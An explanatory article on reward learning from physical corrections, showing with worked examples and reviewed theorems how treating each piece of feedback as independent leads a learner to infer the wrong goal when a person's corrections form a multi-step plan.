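# When a single piece of human feedback makes sense only as part of a multi-step plan

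## How machines infer goals from human feedback

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from their behaviour and feedback. Engineers use it for robots and for the language models behind chatbots when nobody can write the goal down in full. Most methods treat each correction, rating or comment as separate evidence about the goal. But people often give feedback in a planned series, and a step that looks wrong on its own can be right as part of the plan.

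*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes corrections that make sense only as a series. Two robot arms are carrying a full grocery bag towards a wet part of a table. A person wants the bag to reach a dry spot on the other side without the bag tearing or the groceries being crushed, but can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the dry spot changes the gap between the arms, which squeezes or stretches the bag a little. Pushing the second arm the same way restores the bag's shape.

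The first push moved the bag closer to the right place but deformed it on the way. Taken alone, that push suggests a person who cares where the bag ends up but not what happens to the groceries. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a learner that interpreted each push separately made this error.

### Rewards as weighted features

A reward function scores outcomes by how much a person wants them. The person knows this function, at least implicitly, but the reward learner (the system that tries to infer it) does not. Researchers usually narrow the search by assuming that the function is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of an outcome. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, use the example of a robot arm that brings a coffee mug down from a cabinet. One feature measures how upright the mug stays and another how close it stays to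 the table. Two people can agree on the features but weight them differently, because one worries about spills and the other dislikes a mug swinging about at head height. To learn a person's goal, the system then has to estimate only a few weights.

For the grocery bag, take two features that each run from 0 to 1. *Place* measures how near the bag is to the right spot, and *shape* measures how well it keeps its form:

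R = w₁ × place + w₂ × shape

Suppose the person has one of two goals. The careful goal has weights of 2 on place and 3 on shape, while the careless goal has weights of 2 on place and 0 on shape. With invented but plausible feature values, the two pushes score as follows.

| | Place | Shape | Reward under the careful goal | Reward under the careless goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any push | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
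| After the first push | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| After the second push | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

Real systems have more features. Li and colleagues used four for the bag, adding the distance to nearby household objects and the length of the path. Other researchers replace the weighted sum with a neural network but infer the reward from feedback in a similar way.

### From a choice to a belief about the goal

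A learner also needs an assumption about how goals show up in behaviour. The usual one is the noisily rational model, which says that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in roughly this form:

P(c | R) = exp(β × R(c)) / Σ exp(β × R(c′))

Here c is the option the person chose, and the sum runs over every available option c′. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) describe the two extremes in *B-Pref*, a benchmark that tests learning methods on simulated teachers. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the teacher always picks the best option. Between these extremes, a person will often pick the worse of two nearly equal options but seldom one that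 is much worse.

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential from the assumption that a person settles for "good enough", meaning that their choices fall short of the best option by some fixed margin on average. Among all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the noisily rational one requires the fewest further assumptions (technically, it has maximum entropy). A wider margin corresponds to a smaller β.

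The model runs from goals to choices, and the learner needs the reverse. Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(goal | choice) ∝ P(choice | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, the learner's belief before it sees the choice. At the first push, the person can push the arm or leave it alone, and the learner starts with even odds on the two goals. Under the careful goal, pushing scores 2.5 and leaving the arm alone scores 3, so with β = 1 the model gives a push a probability of 0.38. Under the careless goal, the scores are 1 and 0, and the probability is 0.73. The learner's belief in the careless goal therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.38), or about 0.66. If the learner assumes a more rational person and sets β = 5, the same push raises that belief to 0.93, so trusting the person's rationality more makes the learner more confident in the wrong goal.

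The error is in how the choice is described, not in the arithmetic. The description scores the push by the state of the bag directly afterwards, as if the person had been choosing between those two moments and had no second push in mind. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that a learner that has to guess which options a person was choosing from may guess wrong, which makes its inference less accurate.

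Robots often use a shortcut, because a full Bayesian calculation is too slow while somebody is pushing. Losey and colleagues keep a single best estimate of the weights and update it after each push:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the path the person seems to want − features of the robot's path)

The constant α sets the step size. If a push moves the mug closer to the table, the weight on closeness goes up. The first push on the grocery bag raises place by 0.5 and lowers shape by 0.5, so the weight on shape goes down.

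### Kinds of feedback, read as choices

Jeon and colleagues propose that nearly all kinds of feedback, not just pushes, fit the formula above once the researcher has specified what the person could have done instead and what robot behaviour each option stands for. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds on this framework to interpret demonstrations, comparisons, emergency stops and corrections as preferences between paths.

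**Comparisons** are the easiest case. The person sees two behaviours, or two answers from a language model, and picks one, so the learner knows what the options were. The probability of each pick then depends only on the difference in reward between the two options. Comparisons are the main kind of feedback used to train language models, but Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, consider them a very limited way for people to express themselves. They also say that current methods often ignore where a piece of feedback falls within a longer interaction, and a planned series of feedback depends on that information.

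When a person gives a **physical correction**, the options they chose from are implicit. They could have pushed harder, in another direction or not at all. To assign a reward to a push, Jeon and colleagues smoothly bend the robot's planned path so that it passes through the point to which the person moved the arm. They then compare this path with the paths that other pushes would have produced. Larian and colleagues compare the bent path only with the robot's original path. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes a variant in which the person can move objects in the scene as well as the robot.

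**Ratings** are choices from a scale. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulate ratings from 1 to 10 and fit a reward function so that its total over the rated stretch of behaviour is as close as possible to the score. A 7 is informative because the person could have given a 6 or an 8 instead. **Praise and punishment** form a scale with only two options. Jeon and colleagues take praise to mean that the robot did better than the person expected, and punishment to mean that it did worse, because experiments suggest that people judge against their expectations.

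**Written critiques** are harder, since the options include anything the person might have written. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) borrow three categories of feedback from education research. "Good job" evaluates what the learner has just done. "You should have gone to the living room" points to an action it could have taken. "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" describes the preference itself. Their program estimates how positive or negative a remark is, identifies the features it concerns, and adjusts its estimated weights for those features. This takes the remark more or less at face value. A program can learn more by treating the remark as a choice among possible remarks. Jeon and colleagues give the example of the instruction "Do not go into the water", which a robot could satisfy by standing still. The robot can rule out that reading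 because a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

Critiques of language models tend to be longer and to give reasons. In an example from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer compares two messages comforting a friend who has lost his job and objects that one minimises the friend's pain. A preference alone would not have revealed that reason. The researchers also found that when a model correctly predicted which answer people preferred, its stated reasons were flawed in some 20 to 30% of cases. Their method therefore also rewards the model for agreeing with the human critique.

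**Tutoring moves** are the things a teacher does to help a student, such as giving a hint, asking a leading question, showing a worked example, or pausing without giving the answer. The options are the other moves the teacher could have made at that point. Suppose a tutor asks a question when stating the answer would have produced a correct response immediately. An observer who scores moves by the student's next response would wrongly conclude that the tutor cares little about correct answers, the same error as in the grocery bag example.

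### Corrective plans and instrumentally bad feedback

A corrective plan is a series of pieces of feedback that a person chooses for their combined effect. In some plans every piece is an improvement, as when someone lowers the mug and then straightens it. Other plans include instrumentally bad feedback, which immediately makes things worse by the person's own goal but which the person gives because it makes a better final result possible. The first push on the bag is an example under the careful goal, where the reward drops from 3 to 2.5 before rising to 5.

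Judging a push "by the person's own goal" is difficult because whether the push is instrumentally bad depends on the weights the learner is trying to find. Under the careless goal, the same push is an improvement, from 0 to 1. The learner therefore can't tell from the push alone whether it is instrumentally bad.

Instrumentally bad feedback also differs from incomplete feedback. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, a study of 876 corrections by 120 people, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) observe that a corrected movement need not be what the person ultimately wants. It may be an acceptable recovery, preferable to what the robot was about to do. This modest assumption handles partial corrections well, but the first push on the bag violates even this, because the squeezed bag is worse than the one before it. A learner that treats corrections as strict constraints, as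 Larian and colleagues' model does when β grows without limit, keeps only the weights under which the corrected path scores at least as well as the original. For the first push, this requires w₁ to be at least as large as w₂. The learner therefore rules out the careful goal, with weights of 2 and 3, and no later feedback can restore it.

Three other things can make a piece of feedback look wrong, and each calls for a different response.

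A *mistake* is an effect that the person did not intend and that serves no later step. In Losey and colleagues' example, someone pushes the mug towards the table and accidentally also tilts it. They update only the feature that the person most probably meant to change. A whole piece of feedback can also be a mistake, such as a click on the wrong button. Lee and colleagues simulate these mistakes by reversing a teacher's answer 10% of the time, regardless of the stakes.

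*Random noise* is variation without a reason behind it. Someone comparing two almost equally good paths may choose the left one today and the right one tomorrow. The noisily rational model allows for such inconsistencies, which largely cancel out over enough comparisons. The misleading evidence from instrumentally bad steps does not cancel out, because it points the same way each time. For example, whenever a careful person starts to redirect a bag by pushing one arm, the first push deforms the bag.

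In a *change of mind*, the person's goal changes. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the cases. On average, participants changed their answer to the same case about 6 to 20% of the time. Some of these changes were probably due to fatigue or inattention, but some participants seemed to change how they decided, for instance by considering fewer factors. If a participant counts a patient's dependent children in the first session and disregards them in the last, the early answers no longer reflect what that participant wants. In a corrective plan, the early and late feedback reflect the same goal, so discarding the early feedback would lose good evidence.

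When the bag squeezes, a learner may be unable to tell whether the person has made a mistake, no longer cares about the groceries, or has a plan. The next few pieces of feedback help distinguish these cases. A person who has made a mistake will usually undo it, one who no longer cares will leave the bag as it is, and one with a plan will push the second arm, which keeps the bag on course for the dry spot and restores its shape.

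## What it means to treat each piece of feedback as independent

When a second push arrives, a learner needs the probability of the two pushes together, and most methods get it by multiplying. For a series of K corrections, Li and colleagues write the assumption as

P(c₁, …, c_K | goal) = P(c₁ | goal, b₁) × … × P(c_K | goal, b_K)

where c₁ is the first correction and b₁ is what the robot was about to do when the person made it. This is conditional independence: if the learner knew the goal and the robot's current behaviour, earlier and later corrections would tell it nothing more about the present one. Jeon and colleagues use the same product for mixed feedback, so that a demonstration during training, a push during use and a hit on the off switch each contribute one factor.

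The assumption is that one person's corrections are independent *given the goal*. They will still resemble each other because they share that goal. Somebody who steers a bag away from a wet patch today will probably do so tomorrow, so a learner that doesn't know the goal can use today's push to predict tomorrow's. The assumption excludes any further link between corrections, such as a person making one push because they intend to make another in a moment.

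### Why engineers multiply

Multiplying lets the robot learn immediately and with little computation. Losey and colleagues take the logarithm of the product, which turns it into a sum with one term per correction. After some further approximations, this gives the weight update described earlier, which needs only the latest correction, so the robot can discard the older ones and replan while the person's hand is still on the arm. In a fuller treatment, the robot would plan under uncertainty about the goal, but they point out that the solvers of the time could not do this exactly within a second, even for a toy problem with four state variables.

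Scoring whole series also means considering many more alternatives. With three options at each of ten steps, a learner that scores each step separately considers 30 options, while one that scores whole series considers 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Wang and Fitzgerald's 2026 method still treats each piece of feedback as independent. It turns corrections into pairs of better and worse behaviour, then adds up the log-probabilities of the pairs.

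Losey and colleagues make a second simplification alongside the product. Their original model scores a push by its long-run value, which is how well the task can still go if the robot behaves optimally from then on. That takes too long to compute, so they instead use the reward of the path the push seems intended to produce. In a simulated task with one unknown weight, where every push directly improved the path, the two simplifications together raised normalised regret (reward lost compared with ideal behaviour) only slightly, from 0.55 with the fuller calculation to 0.62. For interconnected corrections, they refer readers in a footnote to Li and colleagues, whose method drops the independence assumption.

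One simplification can be made without the other. Larian and colleagues also multiply one factor per step when they interpret a demonstration, but each factor uses the step's long-run value. They score each correction on its own. A small example shows which simplification causes the problem.

### Two arms and one target

A simplified version of the grocery bag example has two arms that start at position 0 and a target at position 1. The person can push one arm per step. Under Goal A, the score is the number of arms at the target minus twice the gap between the arms. Under Goal B, the score is only the number of arms at the target.

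| Position | Score under goal A | Score under goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Both arms at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One arm at the target | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 |
| Both arms at the target | 2 | 2 |

The learner initially gives the two goals equal probability and uses the noisily rational model with β = 1. It observes the person push arm 1 and then arm 2.

Start with the independent reading, which scores each push by its immediate result. At step 1 the person could do nothing, push arm 1 or push arm 2:

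P(push arm 1 | A) = e⁻¹ / (e⁰ + e⁻¹ + e⁻¹) = 0.212

P(push arm 1 | B) = e¹ / (e⁰ + e¹ + e¹) = 0.422

Dividing one by the other gives odds for A of 0.502, so the push counts against A. At step 2 the person could do nothing, push arm 2 or undo the first push:

P(push arm 2 | A) = e² / (e⁻¹ + e² + e⁰) = 0.844

P(push arm 2 | B) = e² / (e¹ + e² + e⁰) = 0.665

These give odds of 1.268 in favour of A. The combined odds are 0.502 × 1.268 = 0.637, so the probability of A is 0.637 / 1.637, or 39%. After observing the person close the gap, the learner therefore rates it more likely than not that the person doesn't care about it.

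The sequence reading compares the series with the other series the person could have given. If the person does nothing at step 1, the same three options recur at step 2, so there are nine two-step plans in all. Three of them end with both arms at 0, four with one arm at the target, and two with both arms there. Scoring each plan by its final state gives

P(arm 1, then arm 2 | A) = e² / (3e⁰ + 4e⁻¹ + 2e²) = 0.384

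P(arm 1, then arm 2 | B) = e² / (3e⁰ + 4e¹ + 2e²) = 0.258

The odds for A are now 1.488, so its probability is 60%. This modest lean toward A seems right, because a person with either goal might well have made both pushes.

If the person does the same thing on ten occasions, the sequence reading multiplies ten factors of 1.488 and gives A a probability of 98%. The independent reading multiplies ten factors of 0.637 and gives A about 1%. More data therefore makes a learner using the independent reading more confident in the wrong answer, whereas it usually protects a learner from a few misleading observations. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern when people pushed real robot arms. Under the independent reading, the true goal sometimes began with a high probability and then lost its lead as corrections accumulated.

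Real people would not complete the plan every time. Suppose they choose among the nine plans with the probabilities assumed in the sequence reading, so they sometimes leave the job half done or undo a push. The independent reading's log-odds for A still fall on average, by 0.33 per series if their goal is A and by 0.52 if it is B. With enough data, the learner settles on B whichever goal the person has.

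### Lost information and systematic distortion

The multiplication itself is innocent. The chain rule of probability lets anyone write a series as a product, provided that each factor takes account of what came before:

P(arm 1, then arm 2 | goal) = P(arm 1 | goal) × P(arm 2 | arm 1, goal)

For a person who chooses among the nine plans, the second push gives odds of 1.268, the same as in the independent reading, because nothing follows it and its immediate result is also its final result. The two readings differ only on the first push. A planner with goal A starts with arm 1 in 45% of series and a planner with goal B in 39%, so the correct odds are 1.173. The independent reading gives 0.502 because it counts only the gap the push opens, not the finished job it makes possible.

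Suppose a learner knows how often each kind of planner opens with arm 1, and how often their second move is a push on arm 2, but ignores any link between the two moves. This learner fully assumes independence, yet it still favours A, with odds of 1.340. The result holds generally because a correct probability for a single piece of feedback cannot, on average, favour the wrong goal, and averages add up in the same way whether or not the pieces are linked. The learner may have the wrong degree of confidence. For example, if a person repeats a comment word for word because the robot failed to react, the learner counts one opinion twice. But over many separate series of feedback, it does not drift towards a false goal.

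| How the learner reads the two pushes | Odds for A after one series | Probability of A after one series | Probability of A after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each push by its immediate result | 0.637 | 39% | 1% |
| The second push only | 1.268 | 56% | 92% |
| Correct probability for each push, link ignored | 1.340 | 57% | 95% |
| The whole series | 1.488 | 60% | 98% |

A learner that ignores the first push in each series loses information and needs more series to become confident, but it eventually learns the right answer. Misreading the first push is far worse. In practice, a learner that assumes independence tends to misread corrections, because it considers each one without those that follow and has little to score except the immediate result.

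As with the grocery bag, a higher β makes the error worse. With β = 5, the sequence reading of one series gives odds of 1.013 for A. A reliable person finishes the job under either goal, so watching them finish is almost no evidence about the gap. Reading the same two pushes independently gives odds of 0.013, so the learner is about 99% sure of B after a single series.

### What it takes to produce the distortion

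The error depends on a limit on what one step can do. If the person could push both arms at once, they would have four options at step 1, and the independent reading of that double push would give

P(both | A) / P(both | B) = 0.810 / 0.534 = 1.515

This favours A and nearly matches the result of reading the two single pushes as a sequence. The learner's method is unchanged, but the person no longer has to pass through a bad state to reach a good one, so the immediate and final results are the same.

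The intermediate state also has to be worse on a feature that the person values. If the penalty in goal A is k instead of 2, then for any k above 0 the first push counts against A and the second counts in its favour. The two effects balance at a k of about 0.57, and above that the series as a whole favours B. With a penalty of 0.57, a half-finished job still scores 0.43 under goal A, which is better than doing nothing. So the learner can go wrong even when the person would call the result of the first push an improvement overall, as long as the push makes one valued feature sufficiently worse.

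Finally, the learner must be considering a rival goal that tolerates the intermediate state better than A does. Goal B puts no weight on the gap, but a rival that subtracts the gap only once is enough, since the independent reading still gives A odds of only 0.68 to 1 against it. If B is replaced with a goal that depends only on the gap, at the same penalty of 2, the independent reading gives A a probability of 78%. The same two pushes and the same method then produce the right answer, because the new rival explains an opened gap even less well than A does.

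The problem remains even when the learner can consider every possible penalty. If its data include only completed series, the independent reading fits best at a k of about 0.28, whatever penalty the person has in mind. Under the sequence reading, larger penalties fit better than smaller ones, but large and very large penalties fit almost equally well because people with either would behave in much the same way.

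### Theorems about wrong models of the person

Scoring each push by its immediate result is one of many wrong ways to model a person. Several groups have studied how much a wrong model can distort the inferred reward, and their answers seem to contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one alarming result and one reassuring one. They measure error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true weights.

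When actions vary continuously, like the force of a push, a tiny error in the learner's model of a person can lead it to get that person's goal badly wrong. For any set of observations and any model, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as one likes, but for whom the squared error in the inferred goal exceeds half the largest possible value. The proof constructs this person specifically for the given observations and model. For example, suppose someone choosing a number between 0 and 1 has a goal that favours numbers near 0, but greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from the model. If the one observed choice falls inside it, the learner infers a preference for numbers near 1.

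The reassuring result bounds the average error:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × average model error

The bound assumes that a single reward function fits the data best. It also assumes strong log-concavity, meaning that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward weights, has a single peak and curves downwards by at least a fixed amount, c. The invented person with the narrow interval violates the second assumption, but so can ordinary behaviour. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is the best move when a reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. Still, their experiments were consistent with the bound. In a simulated lunar-landing game, they built a policy that imitated ten human players, then gradually moved the learner's model towards it. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the model improved.

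Neither result settles what happens with planned feedback. One relies on an error placed around the exact actions that a learner happens to observe, whereas planned corrections are ordinary behaviour. The linear bound guarantees a small reward error only when the model error is small. In the two-arm example, a planner with goal A does nothing at the first step 9% of the time, but the learner's model of that person gives "do nothing" a probability of 58%, a divergence of about 0.53.

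Hong and colleagues also bound the model error for short-sighted people in terms of the discount factor, or how much a person values later rewards compared with immediate ones. Scoring a push by its immediate result is like assuming a discount factor of 0. If the person's true factor is 0.9, with three options and rewards no larger than 2, the bound on the divergence is 108, which is too loose to rule out anything of interest.

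Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for exact conditions instead. They consider a learner that has unlimited data and assumes the person is noisily rational and chooses by long-run value. This learner is certain to find a reward function with the right optimal behaviour if, and essentially only if, the person's most likely actions in every situation are the optimal ones. The person's mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. If the learner must also correctly rank all the suboptimal ways of behaving, it can be wrong only about the value of β.

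The two-arm planner meets the first of these conditions when the learner uses long-run values. Under goal A, pushing either arm is the best opening, and the planner opens with a push 91% of the time. A learner that uses immediate scores rates doing nothing as the best opening under A, but the planner seldom does nothing, so the condition fails at the same step where the calculation went wrong.

A follow-up paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1. It proves that if the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, the distance between two nearly unrelated goals. This is because one can add to any reward function a bonus for entering a state and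 a matching penalty for leaving it. These additions cancel out at the person's true discount factor, so behaviour stays the same, but at a slightly different one they leave a remainder, which outweighs the original goal if the bonuses are large enough.

The 2024 result is compatible with Hong and colleagues' bound, which shrinks to zero as the two discount factors converge, because the two rest on different assumptions. The 2024 result covers the worst case over all reward functions, including those with huge bonuses, while Hong and colleagues assume there is no such ambiguity. Skalse and Abate object that several reward functions fit the data equally well in most real problems, and that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity holds. They also criticise squared distance as a measure, because doubling every reward moves a function a long way without changing what anyone should do. They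 accept that a shorter list of candidate goals might remove the worst cases, as long as the true goal stays on the list. The two-arm example has only two candidates, so the worst-case theorem doesn't cover it, and the evidence for it is the calculation.

Another theorem by Skalse and Abate fits the example more closely. A model tolerates small errors about behaviour only if very different goals always lead to clearly different behaviour, and they prove that the standard noisily rational model does not meet this condition. With a β of 5, planners with goals A and B both almost always finish the job, so their behaviour contains very little evidence of how their goals differ, and a modest mistake in the model is enough to outweigh that evidence.

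All of these theorems describe a person by the probability of each action in each situation. Planned feedback fits that description only if the situation includes how many steps remain. With both arms at 0, a planner with goal A does nothing 9% of the time when another step follows and 58% of the time on the last step. A learner that records only the arms' positions treats these two cases as the same situation.

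### Wrong assumptions about the options

A learner can also understand how people choose but be mistaken about which options they considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give an example in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. A shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they don't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

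Freedman and colleagues sorted errors in a robot's list of a person's options into five classes, according to whether the person had access to the best option and how the robot's list overlapped with the real one. They then simulated demonstrations in four grid worlds containing lava and a goal, and measured how much reward the robot lost by using the wrong list. The median loss was zero in every class, but the averages differed. When the robot's list included everything the person could do plus a better option that the person lacked, the average loss was 0.23. When the list also omitted some of the person's real options, the average rose to 2.06. In that class, the person's choice can be the worst item on the robot's list, in which case the robot infers the opposite of the true goal.

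The problem with the unseen peanuts can also arise in the two-arm example. If the learner wrongly believes that the person could have pushed both arms at once, the odds for A after the first push fall from 0.502 to 0.205, because the person seems to have turned down an easy way to keep the arms level. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers list too many options rather than too few. In their simulations, extra options did slightly more good than harm on average as long as the person had access to the best option, and the worst errors arose only when the robot's list left out some of the person's real options. Their advice is risky when an extra option is better than anything the person could do, as the double push is here.

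They also prove that a wrong list does no harm on average if the person would give the same feedback whichever list was real, and the robot is equally likely to mistake either list for the other. Treating planned feedback as independent meets neither condition. Someone with goal A would most likely do nothing if they had only one step, but nearly always starts with a push when they have two. The mistake also runs in only one direction, because the person always chooses among nine plans while the learner assumes a choice among three single steps.

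Freedman and colleagues set aside cases in which the person chooses something missing from the robot's list, because the robot would detect an apparently impossible choice and could fall back on safe behaviour. This safeguard does not detect a multi-step plan. A list of single steps does not include "arm 1, then arm 2", but it does include each of the two pushes, so the learner never receives a choice that is missing from its list.

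## Corrections that make things worse before they make them better

Li and colleagues avoid the error with the grocery bag by having the robot compare whole series of pushes. Earlier robots that learned from corrections usually assumed that every push was an improvement. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, write the assumption as an inequality:

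R(corrected path) > R(robot's original path)

The correction doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to raise the reward. If someone has the careful goal, their first push on the bag doesn't raise it.

Losey and O'Malley's robot also uses a Kalman filter (a standard method for updating an estimate from noisy measurements) to track how unsure it is about each weight. It can still read too much into one odd push, because in their equations the uncertainty left after a push depends on the robot's surroundings and its current estimate, not on the push itself. They use this to calculate the uncertainty in advance, so the robot can seek out situations where a correction would teach it most. The robot therefore gains as much certainty from a push that squeezes the bag as from any other push in the same situation.

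Losey and colleagues tested their one-feature update, which adjusts only the weight of the feature that changed most, on a simulated person who tended to pull a cup towards their own body while trying to lower it. The person had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, but only 3.56 when it updated one. If the first push on the bag changes the bag's position more than its shape, the robot learns about the dry spot and ignores the squeeze. It may then ignore the recovery too, and never learn that shape matters. If the squeeze is the larger change, the robot learns only the wrong lesson about shape.

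A robot that updates every weight could recover, but only if the second push starts where the first one ended. The second push would then restore as much shape as the first took away, and the two changes to the weight on shape would cancel out. Losey and colleagues' robot, however, replans after each push. If it has learned enough about the dry spot to take the bag there by itself, the person has no reason to push again, and the weight on shape stays too low.

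### How the sequence reading works

As in other work on corrections, Li and colleagues treat a push as a smooth bend in the robot's planned path. Each new push bends the path left by the one before:

path after push i = path after push i−1 + μA⁻¹ × push i

The number μ sets how far a push bends the path, and the matrix A sets how the bend spreads along it. A series of K pushes produces K paths, and the series gets a single score under each candidate goal:

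D = Σ α^(K−i) × R(path i) − γ × Σ (size of push i)²

The first sum adds up the rewards of all the paths, with α reducing the weight of the earlier ones. Li and colleagues count these intermediate paths because they assume a person would not crush the groceries on the way to a good result, even to save a few pushes. The second sum is the person's effort, weighted by γ, and it counts against any goal under which some of the pushes were pointless.

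These scores are not comparable between goals, because a goal with larger weights produces larger rewards. The robot therefore compares each score with the best that the person could have achieved:

P(series | goal) ≈ exp(D − D*)

Here D* is the highest score that any series of K pushes could reach under that goal. A goal keeps its full probability if the person's score equals D*, and loses more probability the further the score falls below D*.

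Finding D* takes the most computation, because the search must choose both when to make each push and how to push. Li and colleagues sample sets of push times at random, find good forces for each set with a gradient-based optimiser, and keep the best result. The search needs only the robot's initial plan, the candidate weights and the settings above, so the robot can do it before anyone touches it. During the task, the robot only has to score the pushes it receives and look up D*.

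### Why the comparison excuses an unavoidable squeeze

The invented rewards for the grocery bag show the effect. With α = 0.5 and effort ignored, a two-step series scores half the reward after the first step plus the full reward after the second.

| Series | Score under the careful goal | Score under the careless goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push arm 1, then arm 2 | 1.25 + 5 = 6.25 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 |
| Leave both arms alone | 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
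| Push arm 1, then undo it | 1.25 + 3 = 4.25 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |
| Push arm 1, then stop | 1.25 + 2.5 = 3.75 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |

Under both goals, the best series of corrections is to push one arm and then the other. Even a careful person has to squeeze the bag to get it to the dry spot, so the squeeze lowers D and D* equally and doesn't affect the comparison between them. The learner's belief in the careful goal therefore stays at 50%.

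If the learner instead compares each push with the best single move at that moment, the squeeze counts against the careful goal. Under that goal, the first push scores 2.5 and leaving the bag alone scores 3, so the push multiplies the goal's probability by exp(−0.5), or 0.61. The second push doesn't make up the loss, because it is the best move under either goal. The learner's belief in the careful goal falls to 38% after one series and 8% after five.

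Interpreting the pushes as a sequence explains the squeeze only after the second push. After the first push, K is 1, so the robot compares that push with the best single push, and its belief in the careful goal drops to the same 38%. That belief returns to 50% after the second push. A robot that acts on its belief between the two pushes can therefore still act on the wrong goal.

The comparison also leaves the two goals tied, whereas the full calculation for two arms and one target slightly favoured the careful goal. The results differ because Li and colleagues replace the sum over all possible series with the single best one. To tell the goals apart, the robot needs to see a push that makes sense under only one of them. A third, small push that only evens out the arms would take effort and gain nothing under the careless goal, so that goal would become less likely.

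The method allows for a worse detour when α is smaller. Suppose the first push lowers the careful reward by x instead of 0.5. The plan then beats leaving the bag alone only if αx is less than 2, so x must be below 4 when α is 0.5 and below 2 when α is 1. If the person accepts a larger drop, the method treats the plan as evidence against their true goal.

### The two experiments

Li and colleagues first ran a browser simulation in which 15 participants used the arrow keys to correct either one robot or a team of two. They could correct only one robot at a time. The robots set off for the wrong destination, and their reward functions had four features: reaching the right destination, keeping formation, avoiding a danger zone and travelling a short distance. The sequence reading was the most accurate in both scenarios, but with one robot the final reading, which uses only the path left after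 all the corrections, was about as accurate.

In the physical experiment, nine people corrected two robot arms carrying an almost full grocery bag. Each person gave corrections in five episodes, making 45 episodes in total, and the robot had to choose among three candidate goals.

| Reading | Accuracy | Episodes with the right goal, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 82.22% | 37 |
| Final | 53.33% | 24 |
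| Independent | 31.11% | 14 |
| Guessing | 33.33% | 15 |

The independent reading did no better than guessing. It would pick the wrong goal every time in the worked example, so its 14 correct answers suggest that real corrections vary more than the example's two clean pushes.

The final reading fails for a different reason. It scores a goal by the reward the last path earns under that goal, minus a penalty for how far the path is from the robot's original plan. With one robot, a person can fix nearly everything, so the last path is close to what they want and their goal is easy to infer. With two arms, the task continues while the person moves from one arm to the other. The last path may keep the right distance from an obstacle in one stretch and hold the bag properly in another, without doing both throughout, so the person's corrections look somewhat careless even when they were careful.

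The worked example doesn't show this problem because the arms wait for the second push, and the bag ends up in perfect shape. The sequence reading handles the harder case better because D* is also limited to what a person could achieve with K pushes. If even the best series leaves some of the path imperfect, the imperfection counts little against the true goal. The final reading also can't help with the task in progress, because it can be used only after the corrections are over.

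### How much the result supports

Accuracy varied widely between participants, with a spread of about 22 percentage points for the sequence reading, 13 for the final reading and 27 for the independent reading. If these figures are standard deviations, rough 95% intervals for the averages are 64 to 100%, 42 to 64% and 9 to 53%, respectively. The sequence reading's lead over the independent reading is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over the final reading is less certain, though the comparison is stronger than the separate intervals suggest because each reading used the same people's corrections. Li and colleagues report no significance tests.

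They also chose the goals themselves. They explained the priorities to the participants, showed them the desired path, and asked them to correct the robot as well as possible with as little effort as possible. This let them check the answers, but it also meant asking people to behave much as the sequence reading assumes they do. Someone at home with a real bag of groceries might push impulsively, change tactics halfway or stop when the result is good enough.

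The three candidates always included the right one. With a longer list, the robot would have to tell apart goals that differ only slightly in how much they penalise a squeeze, and people with such similar goals would make nearly the same pushes. The robot would also have to find D* for every candidate, so preparation would take longer.

Li and colleagues don't give the values of α, γ, μ or A, or explain how they chose them. Only the sequence reading uses α, which sets how much of a detour it allows, so its advantage could depend on choosing α well for this particular task. The method also stores values of D* on the assumption that all the pushes bend the robot's initial plan, but the robot makes a new plan when its beliefs change, so later pushes act on a path that the stored values don't cover.

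Even with these limits, the experiment shows that the problem occurs with real people. Participants were told not to squeeze or stretch the bag, but Li and colleagues explain that nobody could redirect it without doing so a little.

### Corrections about something the robot does not represent

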